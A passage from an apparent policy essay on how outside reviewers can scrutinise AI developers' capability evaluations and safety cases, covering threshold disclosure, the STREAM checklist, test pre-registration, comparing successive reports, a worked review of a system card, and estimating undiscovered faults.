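The criteria matter because OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. If three were enough for "High", o3 had reached it. If "High" required all four, the classification depended on the remaining test, ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions.

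OpenAI told METR that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. So an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI set the thresholds before or after it saw the scores.

METR had also mentioned a difference between the published paper and an earlier draft when it discussed these criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because drafts are confidential. METR did so and told readers about the removal, so they know that the paper changed from the draft but not how.

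### Checklists for reporting tests

A checklist helps reviewers notice when ordinary facts are missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes one for tests of whether a model can provide enough knowledge to help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The table pairs some of the checklist's questions with omissions that each could expose.

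| What STREAM asks for | What its absence could hide |
| --- | --- |
| Results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out | A pass mark chosen after the test |
| The exact model version and the safeguards in use | A model that refused to answer but could have |
| The number of runs and the uncertainty | An unusually low score presented as typical |
| Who the human experts were and how they were recruited | A comparison with exceptional experts, which makes the model look weak |
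| Time allowed to interpret the results before release | A rushed judgment |
| Notable disagreements about what the results mean | An expert who thought the model was dangerous |

If an answer would help an attacker, the developer should give it to an independent body and print a statement from that body in the report. Reviewers can apply the rest of the checklist without the developer's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did so for three reports that companies published before STREAM existed.

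McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM assesses how a test is reported, not the test itself. A developer could answer all of STREAM's questions even if its test measures the wrong thing.

### Registering tests and comparing reports

Registration can reveal a test that the developer never mentioned in its safety case, which a checklist can't do. Before testing starts, the developer gives an outside body a numbered list of the tests it will run. The list includes the model version, the number of attempts, the pass marks and the conclusion that would follow from each result. Afterwards the developer has to account for every test on the list. Drug companies had to do much the same with the FDA, so researchers could later count the antidepressant trials missing from journals.

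METR thinks developers should ideally publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. It accepts that new tests make this difficult, and suggests as a compromise that developers show any changes to the public or to outside reviewers before using them. Readers can't verify registration inside the company, like OpenAI's, so they have to trust the developer.

A developer could still cheat by running tests in secret and then registering only the ones whose results it liked. Honest developers will also run unplanned tests, often because a model did something strange. They should be free to do so, provided they label those tests as unplanned.

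Reviewers can also compare successive reports, which takes little effort and needs no permission. They should look for tests that disappear, definitions that change, and numbers repeated without their qualifications, as happened to the survey result between the system card and the later reports. Changed conclusions also need an explanation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low in February 2026 and low in August. A reviewer would want to know how much of the change came from new models and how much from new evidence about old ones. Comparing reports won't reveal anything that a developer leaves out of all of them.

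### One procedure, tried on a system card

These methods fit together in the following order. An outsider can do steps 1, 2 and 4 alone.

1. Restate the claims, write out the inferences and search for defeaters.
2. Apply a checklist to each test that a claim depends on.
3. Obtain the plan the developer wrote before testing, and match every planned test to a result.
4. Compare the wording with other reports on the same model and on earlier ones.
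5. Ask for the missing evidence, question staff who haven't seen the official answers, and log every refusal.
6. Mark each gap as answered, accepted or open, and judge whether it is material.
7. Publish the list with a statement of conditions (AEF-1 provides a format) and say what would make the review out of date.

Reviewers can apply the procedure to a short summary passage in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that the model was well below the company's human engineers at AI research and on the expected trend, and that METR's testing was consistent with this. Anthropic also judged that the model hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

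| Claim | Question for Anthropic | Why the answer could matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well below human engineers | Could the model greatly speed up research without matching an engineer? | METR had argued in May that research could accelerate dangerously before AI fully automates it |
| On the expected trend | Did Anthropic draw the trend line before it tested the model? | A line redrawn to fit the new result will seldom show a surprise |
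| METR's testing was consistent | What result would have been inconsistent? | A test too weak to detect the ability would also be consistent |
| Below CB-2 | What result would have crossed the threshold, and did anyone think the model had crossed it? | Anthropic called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models |

The passage is a summary, so a reviewer should look for the answers in the rest of the card before asking Anthropic. She should also check the claim about METR against METR's own publications. METR's list of model evaluation reports up to September 2026 includes none on Mythos 5, though METR may have described the testing elsewhere. Until she knows what METR did, she should mark the claim as unresolved and give it little weight.

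Anthropic handled the weapons claim better because it supplied the main defeater itself, writing that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader can accept that the model is below CB-2 and still conclude that its safety depends heavily on the safeguards. The reviewer should therefore ask next for evidence that the safeguards work and a list of everyone who can use the model without them.

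### What reviewers still miss

Few outsiders would have thought to ask for such a list before August 2026. That month, The Next Web reports, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A reviewer who asked whether the filters worked could have received an accurate and reassuring answer without learning that they didn't cover these users.

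METR's list of assumptions for the pilot included a broad one to catch omissions. Anthropic had to say whether it had shared everything that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. A developer that wants to hide something then has to make a false statement, which the law treats more strictly than silence. But this doesn't help reviewers find facts that the person answering doesn't know.

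Checklists can also give false reassurance. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The adviser on the Nimrod aircraft signed off a safety case without reading the reports, and a completed checklist would make such a sign-off easier. Reviewers should therefore start with the step the conclusion depends on most, even if every box is ticked.

Nobody seems to have measured how often separate teams find the same faults in an AI safety case. Barrett and colleagues had each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it, which helps prevent groupthink, but the reviewers were all on one team. Bayes' rule requires numerical estimates of the strength of the evidence, which the team declined to give because they would have been too subjective.

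Two teams working separately could estimate how many faults they had both missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the faults that the first team found. If it also found half of all the faults, its 15 imply a total of about 30, of which the two teams have found 25. If only three faults were on both lists, the same reasoning gives a total of about 100, with about 68 undiscovered.

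The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. Teams that read the same documents and learned the same method will tend to overlook the same faults, so the true number would be higher than the estimate. No team would find a fault that leaves no trace in the material the developer shares.
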